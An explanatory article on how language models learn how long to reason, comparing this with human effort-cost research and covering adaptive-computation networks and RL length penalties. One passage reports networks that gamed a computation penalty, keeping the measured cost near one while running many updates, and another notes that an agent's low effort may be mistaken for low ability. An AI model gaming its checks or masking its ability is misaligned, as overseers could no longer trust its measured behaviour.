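# Learned reasoning length in language models and its likeness to human effort costs

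## What is an effort cost, and what would count as one in a language model?

Reasoning length is the amount of text a language model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. Some questions get a few lines of working and others get many pages. Models mostly learn how much to write during training, since nobody decides the length for each question. People also vary how hard they think. According to a fairly well-tested account in psychology, people find mental effort costly, weigh that cost against what they stand to gain, and put in less effort when the gain is small. Language models might do something similar, or their reasoning length might vary for more mundane reasons.

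The answer bears on the older question of how independent any agent's competence can be of its goals. Competence here means how well the agent could perform a task if it used the computation the task needs. An agent that decides how much to think based on what it wants will do worse at tasks it cares little about, and an observer who sees only the results may mistake its lack of interest for a lack of ability.

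### Tokens, traces and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It produces one token at a time, and each new token takes another round of computation. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in training to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. For example, it might calculate 17 × 24 by splitting the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, adding 340 and 68, and checking the sum before answering 408. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, and reasoning length is the number of tokens in it.

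Much of the training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts, the program marks them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer after 500 tokens gets the same reward as a correct answer after 20,000. The model still learns an allocation policy, which is a rule for reasoning longer on some inputs than on others.

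Token counts are a convenient but imperfect measure of thinking. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compares the traces of six reasoning models with human response times, but treats token counts only as a measure of behaviour, because researchers still dispute how the written trace relates to the computation inside the network. Models also split text into tokens differently, so counts from different models are not directly comparable. It is safer to compare how much a single model writes on different tasks.

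### Whose cost?

The company that runs a language model bears the expense of each token, in electricity and time. The model could still generate tokens without limit, behaving as if thinking had no effort cost.

Developers can also include a penalty for length in the training reward. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method of this kind by De Sabbata and colleagues (2024). The reward for a reasoning trace is how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty for each token. Models trained on this reward wrote longer traces for harder problems. Because the penalty is applied during training, researchers would still need to test whether the finished model trades length against gain in situations the training never covered, such as when a user explains that a particular answer matters a great deal.

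"Effort cost" here means the value an agent gives up, or acts as if it gives up, by thinking more. The agent's behaviour must follow a pattern that such a cost would explain and simpler accounts would not. The agent doesn't have to feel strain or calculate the cost. Experiments on people mostly use the same standard, though it may seem low for a claim about costs.

### How people ration mental effort

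Psychologists assumed for decades that people avoid mental work when they can. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, could find no direct test of this assumption, so they ran six experiments. In the first, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards, each card showing a digit. If the digit was blue, they said whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. Both decks contained both tasks, and neither deck paid better. The only difference was that the colour matched the previous card 90% of the time in one deck and 10% of the time in the other, which the experimenters did not tell participants. Switching between tasks takes mental control, and people chose the deck with fewer switches on 68% of trials.

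The experiment addresses several simpler explanations for the preference for the easy deck. People might want to leave the laboratory sooner, so the experimenters told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did. People might dislike making mistakes, but the 14 participants who made more mistakes on the easy deck chose it even more often, 80% of the time. Twelve participants said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks but still chose the easy one on 71% of trials, so a person can evidently act on a cost without being able to report it.

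The preference for easier tasks is moderate on average and varies between people. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 people performed a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, the options were adjusted to each participant's skill. When the two levels of demand were close, participants were roughly indifferent, and some preferred the harder option. Findings on ability point in different directions. Kool and colleagues found more avoidance among people who were slower at switching tasks, while the 800-person study found slightly more among people with higher IQs, so a person's ability can't be inferred directly from their willingness to work.

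A preference between decks shows the direction of an effort cost but not its size. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured the size in money. Participants practised the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one after another and the participant says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back is easy and the 4-back is unpleasant. Participants then chose between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less, and the experimenters adjusted the smaller offer until the two were equally attractive. To avoid the 4-back, young adults were willing to give up $1.02 of the $2.00 and older adults $1.60.

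Participants in that study were paid for keeping up their effort, whatever their score, so fear of losing money through errors cannot easily explain the price. The price also rose with N after adjusting statistically for each person's accuracy and speed. But the procedure never offered less money for the harder task, so it could not have detected anyone who liked the challenge.

Higher pay buys more effort. In the last of their experiments, Kool and colleagues had people play a game in which they could win either by filling a board with pieces or by clearing it. Sometimes the number of pieces jumped without warning, so that the opposite goal was suddenly nearer. Unpaid players tended to stick with the goal they already had, because changing over took thought, even though this made the game longer. They made the slow choice 43% of the time after a jump, against 34% at the start of a game,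 when they had no habit to overcome. With a few cents for each finished game, the figures were 32% and 30%, and the gap was no longer statistically detectable. (Ten cents worked no better than one cent, perhaps because one cent had already removed most of the reluctance.)

More effort does not always improve answers. Enke, Gneezy and their co-authors gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems on which intuition tends to mislead people, and raised the stakes by a factor of 100, to more than a monthly income. Response times rose by 40%, but performance improved very little or not at all. Tests for an effect of stakes should therefore measure thinking as well as scores, in models as much as in students.

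### The expected value of control

The standard way of writing this trade-off down comes from Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*. Control is whatever keeps a person on a task when habit or distraction pulls the other way. Their running example is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "green" in red letters and has to name the colour of the letters. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. A control signal has an identity (attend to the colour) and an intensity (how strongly). The expected value of a signal in a given situation, or state, is

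EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

To evaluate a control signal, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that amount of control, adds up the results, and subtracts the cost of the control itself, which rises with intensity. The value of an outcome includes any immediate reward or loss, plus a discounted share of the value of whatever the person can do afterwards. The best signal has the highest total. Shenhav and colleagues also propose that a particular region at the front of the brain does this calculation, but the formula does not depend on the anatomy.

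The expected value of control is closely related to the value of computation, a quantity used in work on metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. Oh and Gobet define the value of computation as the expected improvement in the quality of a decision from a further piece of thinking, minus the cost of that thinking. The expected value of control compares whole levels of effort, while the value of computation is more natural for asking whether the next step is worth taking. An agent that gets one of them right will usually get the other right too.

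### A worked example with a token budget

Suppose an agent must fix its budget in advance and spend all of it. It chooses t, in thousands of tokens, and its chance of a correct answer is 1 − exp(−t/τ). The symbol τ (tau) stands for difficulty, also in thousands of tokens: a budget equal to τ gives a 63% chance of success, and each further τ removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure. A correct answer is worth V and a wrong one is worth nothing. Each thousand tokens costs λ (lambda). The expected net value is

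V · (1 − exp(−t/τ)) − λt

which is the expected value of control with two possible outcomes and with t as the intensity. Another thousand tokens adds value at the rate (V/τ) · exp(−t/τ) and costs λ. The agent should stop adding tokens where the two are equal, and solving for t gives the best budget:

t* = τ · ln(V/(λτ))

If V is below λτ, even the very first token costs more than it returns, and the best budget is zero.

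The table sets λ at 0.05. The last column doubles the value of a correct answer and leaves everything else alone.

| Difficulty τ | Best budget at V = 1 (thousand tokens) | Chance of success | Net value | Best budget at V = 2 (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 75% | 0.40 | 10.4 |
| 15 | 4.3 | 25% | 0.03 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 13.9 |

In the row for τ = 5, the first thousand tokens raise the chance of success by 18 percentage points, worth 0.18, at a cost of 0.05. After 6.9 thousand tokens, another thousand would add about 0.045, which is less than their cost.

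The best budget rises with difficulty and then falls. With these numbers, it peaks at a difficulty of about 7.4. Beyond that, the agent puts less and less effort into problems as they get harder, until it stops trying.

Doubling V adds τ · ln 2 to any budget that was already above zero, which is about 700 tokens on the easiest problem in the table and 10,400 on the problem with τ = 15. So stakes should matter most on hard problems, unless a problem is so hard that its budget stays at zero even with the higher reward. Some evidence from people fits this prediction. Pupils widen with mental effort, and in *Pupil Size Sensitivity to Listening Demand Depends on Motivational State*, the prospect of money widened them more when listening was hard than when it was easy. In *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation*, which used a Stroop task with just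 20 participants, a higher reward kept people's pupils larger as they took in the offer, but only in the hard condition. Pupils also respond to arousal and attention, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The exact numbers depend on the exponential curve, which is a convenient assumption. Real problems can have success curves that stay flat for a long time and then jump. But whatever the shape of the curve, raising V never lowers the best budget, and multiplying V and λ by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

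### Five signatures to look for

An agent with an effort cost should leave five marks on its behaviour.

1. It thinks more on harder problems, up to the point where they stop being worth the trouble.
2. It thinks more when the stakes are higher, where stakes means how much a correct answer is worth at a fixed level of difficulty.
3. Given two tasks with equal rewards, it avoids the more demanding one. In the table, net value falls from 0.80 to 0.40 as τ goes from 1 to 5, although a correct answer is worth the same in both cases.
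4. It quits, or never starts, when the expected return falls below the cost, as happens at τ = 20. (Quitting partway through an attempt needs a further rule, because the agent learns things as it goes.)
5. It trades effort against reward at a consistent exchange rate, so that the price one infers from some of its choices predicts the others.

Half of the 0.40 gap between those two net values comes from the extra tokens and half from the lower chance of success. A model that picked the easier task might therefore just be picking the one it is more likely to get right, with no cost of thinking involved. We can rule this out as Kool and colleagues did, by looking for avoidance where the easier option brings no gain in accuracy. They also address the objection that the idea of effort costs is impossible to refute, because when people do crosswords for fun, a defender can always reply that some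 hidden pleasure outweighed the cost. They answer that the theory makes a firm prediction when the other rewards are equal or very small, so that is the condition to test.

The exchange rate is the most demanding of the five, and it can be made quite exact. An experimenter can estimate τ by capping a model at various lengths and recording how often it succeeds. Rearranging the budget formula then gives the cost implied by any observed length, λ = (V/τ) · exp(−t/τ). If an agent spends 6.9 thousand tokens at τ = 5 and 4.3 thousand at τ = 15, the implied cost is 0.05 both times. If it had spent 9 thousand on the harder problem, the implied cost there would be 0.037, and the difference would need an explanation.

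People do not pass the strictest version of this test, which requires a constant λ. In a second experiment, Westbrook and colleagues offered either $1 or $5 for the harder memory task. If effort had a fixed price in cents, the 3-back would have lowered the value of both offers by the same amount. It lowered the value of the $1 offer by 40 cents and the $5 offer by $1.93, which is close to a fixed percentage. The human exchange rate does rise steadily with the load and carry over from one offer to another. It would be unfair to hold language models to a standard that people don't meet, so the test should require only some stable rule relating effort to reward.

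More thought on harder problems is by far the easiest of the five to find, but it is weak evidence on its own. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 36 for two six-digit numbers. A program that does long multiplication has no preferences or effort costs, yet it takes more steps on bigger numbers, as any procedure does on longer problems. Researchers have found that models' reasoning length tracks human response time, but this alone doesn't show whether the models are weighing anything up. Wang points out that two agents can agree on which problems are hard while one drops a hard problem early and the other writes on at length and still gets it wrong.

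The budget example also shows how an effort cost differs from a mere procedure. The procedure takes more steps as the problem grows, whatever a correct answer is worth. An agent with an effort cost should think less once a problem is hard enough, and should think more again if someone raises the reward.

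## How can a network vary the computation it spends on an input?

The standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has little ability to vary how much computation it uses from one input to another. It is a fixed stack of layers, and every token passes through each layer once. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then processes the result. Later tokens take slightly more computation because they have more earlier tokens to attend to, but that increase depends on their position and not on their difficulty, so producing a comma takes about as much computation as producing the answer to 17 × 24.

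A network can vary its computation in two ways. It can write more tokens, as reasoning models do, or engineers can build it to run some of its layers a variable number of times before each token. The second approach is older than reasoning models, and researchers added an explicit penalty for computation to it early on.

### Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state (a list of numbers) from each item to the next. It normally updates this state once per item. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a recurrent network that can update its state several times per item.

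1. After update number n, a small extra component called the halting unit reads the state and outputs a number hₙ between 0 and 1.
2. The network adds these numbers up and stops at the first update, N, where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without that slack the network could never stop after a single update, because h₁ is always below 1.
3. Each update before the last gets hₙ as its weight. The last one gets the remainder, R = 1 − (h₁ + … + hₙ₋₁) with n = N, so the weights add up to 1.
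4. The output is the weighted average of the outputs after each update, and the network averages its states in the same way.

Suppose the halting unit outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.1, so the network stops after three updates and the remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Left alone, the network would tend to go on for as long as it could. So Graves added a ponder cost of N + R for each item, which is 3.6 in the example, and trained the network to minimise

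prediction error + λ · (sum of ponder costs)

where λ is the price of computation (Graves writes it as τ). The remainder is there for a technical reason. N changes only in whole steps, so the small adjustments of training get no guidance from it. R changes smoothly: raising h₁ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5. If training keeps raising the early values, the total eventually reaches the threshold one update sooner.

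Graves chose λ by hand, and the network learned how many updates to make for each input under that setting. In one test, the network received up to 64 digits, each 1 or −1, and had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. Without the extra updates, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With λ at 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew in proportion to the number of digits, and it generally grew faster when λ was lower. When λ was too high, the networks made about the same number of updates for every input and did much worse on the long ones.

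The networks weren't always efficient. On a test with chains of logic gates, some took more than ten updates to evaluate a single gate, the easiest case. But Graves also trained networks to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, and these used computation more sensibly. They made more updates at spaces, and more still at commas and full stops, but no extra updates on random ID numbers, which are about as hard to predict as text can be. More computation can't help predict a random number, so an agent that weighs the benefit of computation against the effort shouldn't do more of it there.

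Graves also tried penalizing the *expected* number of updates, calculated from the halting probabilities, but the networks learned to keep this number near one while running many updates. They put most of the halting probability on the first update, kept going, and made the numbers in the final state so large that it dominated the average.

### PonderNet and its hidden price

Adaptive Computation Time is very sensitive to λ, and its training signal for computation passes only through the last update. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed what the halting unit predicts. Its output qₙ is now the probability of stopping at step n, given that the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

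pₙ = qₙ · (1 − q₁) · … · (1 − qₙ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the network stops after a step it has reached. If q is 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for the first three steps, the network stops after the first, second and third steps with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and it takes 2.2 steps on average. In use, a random draw after each step determines whether the network stops.

PonderNet also uses a different training loss. Adaptive Computation Time averages the predictions and scores the average, while PonderNet scores the prediction at every step and averages the scores, weighted by pₙ. PonderNet then adds β · KL(p ‖ prior), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the halting distribution p is from a reference distribution, the prior. The prior is geometric, with the same chance g of stopping at every step, so it averages 1/g steps.

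Banino and colleagues say that they don't explicitly minimise the number of steps, and that the prior encourages the network to explore different stopping times. That is true, but a geometric prior contains a price all the same. Each further step multiplies the prior's probability by 1 − g, and writing out the divergence gives

β · KL(p ‖ prior) = λ · (average number of steps) − β · H(p) + constant, where λ = −β · ln(1 − g)

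H(p) is the entropy of the halting distribution, which measures how spread out it is. The loss therefore includes a fixed penalty per step and decreases as the entropy rises. With β = 0.01 and g = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.001 per step, in the units of the prediction loss.

On the odd-or-even test, a network with a prior average of 10 steps settled at about 3 steps. Banino and colleagues then trained networks on inputs of up to 48 digits and tested them on inputs of 49 to 96 digits. PonderNet used about 5 steps and got nearly all of them right, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance.

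### Early exit, rationing and loops

Later work brought variable depth to transformers. The simplest version is early exit, which *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) applies to text generation. After each layer, the system checks the network's confidence in the next token and stops once that confidence passes a threshold. Whoever runs the model can set the threshold to trade computation against confidence. Early exit complicates attention, because later tokens need to attend to what each layer computed for earlier tokens, and nothing was computed for a token at the layers it skipped.

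*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) caps computation instead of penalising its use. The network scores all the tokens, and a layer processes a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones while the rest skip it. This makes the total computation predictable, but because tokens are ranked only against others in the same passage, a difficult passage gets no more computation than an easy one of the same length.

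Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, can increase the total computation spent on an input. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes three parts: an opening section that encodes the input, a block of layers that runs repeatedly with the same weights, and a closing section that turns the result into a prediction. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Geiping and colleagues, presents a model of this kind that gets much better at reasoning tasks when it runs more loops. It can run up to 50, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). But returns diminish with each added loop. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) finds that accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the loops improves accuracy by about the same amount.

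The Ouro models are probably the best-known looped models with a learned stopping rule. Zhu, Wang and colleagues released them in two sizes with *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). The models run their layers up to four times per token, and an exit gate much like PonderNet's halting unit gives the probability of stopping after each loop. Zhu and colleagues first trained the gate with a uniform prior, which favours no depth over another, because they wanted difficulty alone to determine when the model stops. The uniform prior amounts to setting λ to zero in the formula above.

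A second stage of training reintroduces a penalty for extra loops. Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the network, measured how much each loop reduced the prediction error, and trained the gate to continue when the reduction was more than 0.005. This criterion is very close to the value of computation, although it covers only the next loop. The training signal is also rather weak. The gate's target probability of continuing is σ(50 · (improvement − 0.005)), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, but Zhu and colleagues count a loop that makes things worse as an improvement of zero, so even a useless loop has a target of 0.44.

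### Do harder inputs get more steps?

Hard tokens gain more from extra steps. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) sorted tokens into ten groups by how badly the network predicted them before any looping. Six loops cut the prediction error by 5.02 in the hardest group and 0.49 in the easiest, though tokens that start with a large error also have more room to improve. The network's gate, which controls how much each loop can change the state, was almost uncorrelated with difficulty (correlations between −0.07 and −0.04).

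Ouro's gate has a similar problem. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all tokens exit after the second or third loop. The threshold the user picks largely determines which, and most tokens exit at the same depth as the token before. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the prior, which pulls every token's halting distribution towards the same spread-out shape, whether the token is easy or hard. They instead applied the prior to the average distribution over a whole batch, so that some tokens could stop at once if others kept going. Exits then varied widely, and in the few samples they inspected, the tokens that exited early were things like commas and spaces. They had the resources to test this only on models with 160 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the smaller Ouro has.

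Learned gates can give harder inputs more loops when the task is clean enough. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, and the gates exited later on longer expressions. But a model with no gate did better. It was trained to predict well at every depth and stopped once its leading answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up. It reached 99% accuracy with about 1.5 loops on average, while the gated models trained with the same prior needed 2.8 or more to reach 95% and never reached 98%. The results were closer on Ouro. Across twelve pairings of model and benchmark, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five and used fewer loops in seven.

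*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Stopping each token once its state had nearly stopped changing matched the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94, whereas a trained router needed nearly all eight. Such a rule gives hard inputs more steps, just as long multiplication takes more steps for longer numbers. Its threshold stays the same however much a right answer is worth, so the rule does not weigh computation against reward.

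In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained models with up to eight loops, some with a halting unit that learned from a blend of the states after every loop. These units predicted that tokens needed fewer than four loops on average, but the tokens ran 7.6 to 7.9. The standard rule stops a token when its accumulated halting probability reaches 90%, so a token with 18% of its probability on the eighth loop runs all eight, even if its predicted average is low.

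Scoring every loop separately, as PonderNet does, fixed this only when the prior was strong. Wu and colleagues had to raise β from 0.01 to 0.1, which raises λ from about 0.003 to 0.03 per loop in the formula above. With the stronger prior and a looser stopping threshold, tokens ran about three loops, and the model beat one that ran the same number without a halting unit. When Wu and colleagues randomly shuffled the loop counts among tokens, the model lost about two-fifths of its lead, so part of the lead came from giving more loops to the tokens that benefited from them. Most of the lead disappeared when the model generated 32 texts at once, because every pass had to wait for its slowest token, a delay that the per-token penalty in the loss did not account for.

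### Depth compared with written reasoning

Training a looped model can penalize each loop and balance that penalty against the error in predicting one token, which may be as minor as a comma. A length penalty on written reasoning applies to each token of the trace and is usually balanced against whether the final answer is correct, which is much closer to the trade-off in the human experiments. Neither trade-off has to reflect how much an answer matters, however. In Graves's loss and in Ouro's, λ and the value of a good prediction are both fixed, so nothing in the training would teach the network to use more computation when an answer matters more.

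The stopping decision is also visible in different ways in written traces and looped models. Anyone who can read a trace can see where it ends and what came just before. A looped model leaves no text between loops, but its gate outputs a probability that someone with access to the network's internals can record, as researchers did with Ouro in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). They could also see which token the model would have produced after each loop. These measurements are more precise than a trace, but they are no use to an ordinary user, who can't access the internals.

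A user or operator can change either kind of stopping, within limits. Whoever runs Ouro can move the exit threshold or fix the number of loops, but can't change the λ used to train the gate. Cutting loops can make the output much worse. Mishra and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro model scored 47% on a broad knowledge and reasoning test with four loops and 16% with two. Another looped model, built for two loops, produced gibberish with one. With written reasoning, a user can often ask for more or less of it, or choose an effort setting. A request in the prompt could affect Ouro's gate only through the network's state, and the gate's training didn't connect such requests to the number of loops.

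Rewards for correct final answers haven't shaped Ouro's gate either. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the standard software for quickly generating many attempts is designed for networks in which every token takes the same path. When they fixed the depth at four loops to get around this, training ran normally but scores did not improve. The versions of Ouro trained for reasoning also write out traces, so they must stop looping at the right point for each token and end the trace at the right point.

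## How does training teach a model how long to reason?

A model that reasons in writing ends its trace by producing a closing marker, not through a halting unit. The marker is an ordinary token, so training can raise or lower its probability. How long the model learns to reason therefore depends on which of its attempts training makes more likely.

### Rewarding only the answer

The best-known case is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a model that had learned only to continue text and trained it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct maths answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and a second reward covered the format of the response. Neither reward depended on length, but the average response grew steadily longer over 10,400 training steps, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.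 Its accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The lack of a penalty for using more tokens probably explains much of this. When λ is zero in the budget formula, any increase in the chance of a correct answer justifies another thousand tokens. Training makes rechecking more likely when the model rechecks a calculation and catches a mistake, and a recheck that finds nothing doesn't lower the reward.

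The limit on answer length also influenced this process. R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer until step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. As the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out, an answer cut off at the limit can earn zero even if its reasoning so far is sound, so a limit acts like a heavy penalty on the last few tokens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) saw this in *AdaptThink* when they trained a small reasoning model on correctness alone. Its responses to competition problems first shrank to about 3,500 tokens, as it stopped producing answers that overran, and then grew.

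Reasoning traces can settle well below the length limit. The same survey reports that Light-R1, a replication of DeepSeek's work, settled at about 9,000 tokens under a limit of 24,000, and that DAPO, another replication, settled at about 5,000 under a limit of 16,000. In *Rank-R1* (2025), which trained models to rank search results, rewards rose throughout training with no noticeable change in length, perhaps because the task was too simple to need long reasoning. Length alone also doesn't produce accuracy. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reward long responses directly, which made the responses much longer but barely changed accuracy.

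Developers can also teach length by example. Before applying reinforcement learning to R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained it on a small set of written reasoning traces. For sums such as 5 + 4, DeepSeek had another model produce deliberately brief traces. R1 may be brief on easy questions partly because it copies these.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek trained both models with a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works as follows.

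1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. The procedure adjusts the network so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the network for drifting too far from a reference copy.

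Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. So when the reward depends only on correctness, a model learns about length from the questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

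An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually applies the drift penalty at every token. DeepSeek notes that these penalties accumulate over a long answer, so PPO may discourage long answers even if no one intended it. GRPO instead adds the drift penalty to the loss separately. PonderNet's prior contained a similar implicit penalty on longer computation.

### A bias towards long wrong answers

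GRPO can also distort length in the other direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced the distortion to a division in the loss. The standard version averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over the answers in the group. For an answer with advantage A and length L, ignoring the limit on the size of adjustments, the push on each token is

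A / L

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each of its tokens gets a push of −0.001 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.0001 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Short wrong answers therefore become rare faster than long ones, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, training favors short ones, because an advantage of +1 gives each token of a shorter answer a stronger positive push.

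The bias thus favours shorter responses when the model is right and longer ones when it is wrong. A model can't reliably predict whether it will be right, but it may well be able to detect the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. If so, the bias would teach it to write more on hard questions, whether or not the extra text helps. The bias in the loss would then be enough to produce the first signature of an effort cost, longer reasoning on harder problems.

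Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum permitted length. With a constant of 10,000, both wrong answers in the example get −0.0001 per token. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.24 if one is correct and 0.5 if eight are, so dividing by it gives the first question roughly twice the weight of the second.

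To test the correction, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition maths using both versions. In both cases, responses lengthened as rewards rose. Under standard GRPO, they kept lengthening after rewards began to level off, while the corrected version limited this growth. On five maths benchmarks, the corrected version made wrong answers substantially shorter and maintained accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports supporting evidence from a related training method that also divides by length. Models that learned from both correct and wrong answers wrote more than models that learned from correct answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also tested the corrected loss and found the same pattern in accuracy as with the uncorrected loss, which fits the view that the bias mostly affects length.

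It is hard to say how much the bias contributed to DeepSeek's length curve. Liu and colleagues suspect that it played a part, and they found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. But the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, and responses also grew under the corrected loss. The starting model already wrote things like "wait" and rechecked its work before any reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that training amplified this habit because it increased reward, and that the bias, where present, exaggerated the result.

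### A direct price on tokens

The simplest way to discourage waste is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.9 and one of 6,000 tokens scores 0.7. If these are the only two answers in the group, the mean score is 0.8, so training makes the short answer more likely and the long one less likely, although both are correct.

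Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which turns the differences of 0.1 and −0.1 into 1 and −1. A token penalty a thousand times smaller would give the same result. So when a model always gets a question right, the pressure to shorten its answers hardly depends on the size of the penalty. The size matters on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, because there the reward for being right competes with the reward for using fewer tokens. Even a flat penalty can therefore push much harder for brevity on easy questions than on hard ones.

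The effect of a length penalty also depends on whether it applies to wrong answers. If it does, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens scores −0.1 and one of 10,000 tokens scores −0.5, so the model learns to give up early on questions it has no chance of solving. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the model has no such incentive.

To compare several methods, Zhang and colleagues re-ran them on two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the same 40,000 training problems. The table shows the average change from the original models on three maths tests, ranging from primary-school word problems to AIME. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

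| Method | Length, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Length, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct penalty (Arora and Zanette) | −25.3% | +2.0 | −8.8% | +1.0 |
| Shortening with a constraint on accuracy (O1-Pruner) | −33.9% | −1.0 | −24.7% | −2.7 |
| Difficulty-adaptive (DAST) | −42.1% | −0.6 | −33.4% | −3.2 |
| Choice of whether to reason (AdaptThink) | −53.0% | +2.4 | −40.1% | +2.3 |

The direct penalty saved the fewest tokens but didn't reduce accuracy. The comparison deserves some caution because AdaptThink is Zhang and colleagues' own method, they picked the point in its training where accuracy and length were well balanced, and the AIME test has only 30 problems.

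### A target length in the prompt

A user may want a short answer today and a thorough one tomorrow, which a fixed price can't provide. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction to each training question, "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for an answer of n tokens was

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |N − n|

The model's score drops by 0.3 for every 1,000 tokens its output is over or under the target. If the request is for 3,600 tokens and the model correctly answers a simple sum in 600, it scores 0.1. This version, L1-Exact, therefore learns to match the requested length, even when that means padding its output.

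A second version, L1-Max, treats N as a maximum length. A wrong answer scores zero whatever its length, while a correct answer scores 0.5 at exactly N, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. Training therefore encourages L1-Max to use less than the limit as well as to stay within it.

On maths problems, both versions kept the average length within about 3% of the target, though on other subjects the error was 20–40%. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than a comparable model trained without any length constraint. L1-Max matched that model, often with as little as half the tokens L1-Exact used. Training also improved accuracy on short traces. At around 720 tokens per problem, L1-Max solved 46.2% of four sets of maths problems, while an ordinary model of the same size solved 41.0% using slightly more tokens.

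At least one developer has used this method in a released model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean model on the L1-Exact reward for about 300 steps and then on the L1-Max reward for about 100, with targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Because neither reward leaves the length wholly to the model, that length doesn't reveal much about a learned effort cost, just as a 500-word essay doesn't reveal much about how hard the student finds writing if the teacher asked for 500 words.

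### Penalties that depend on difficulty

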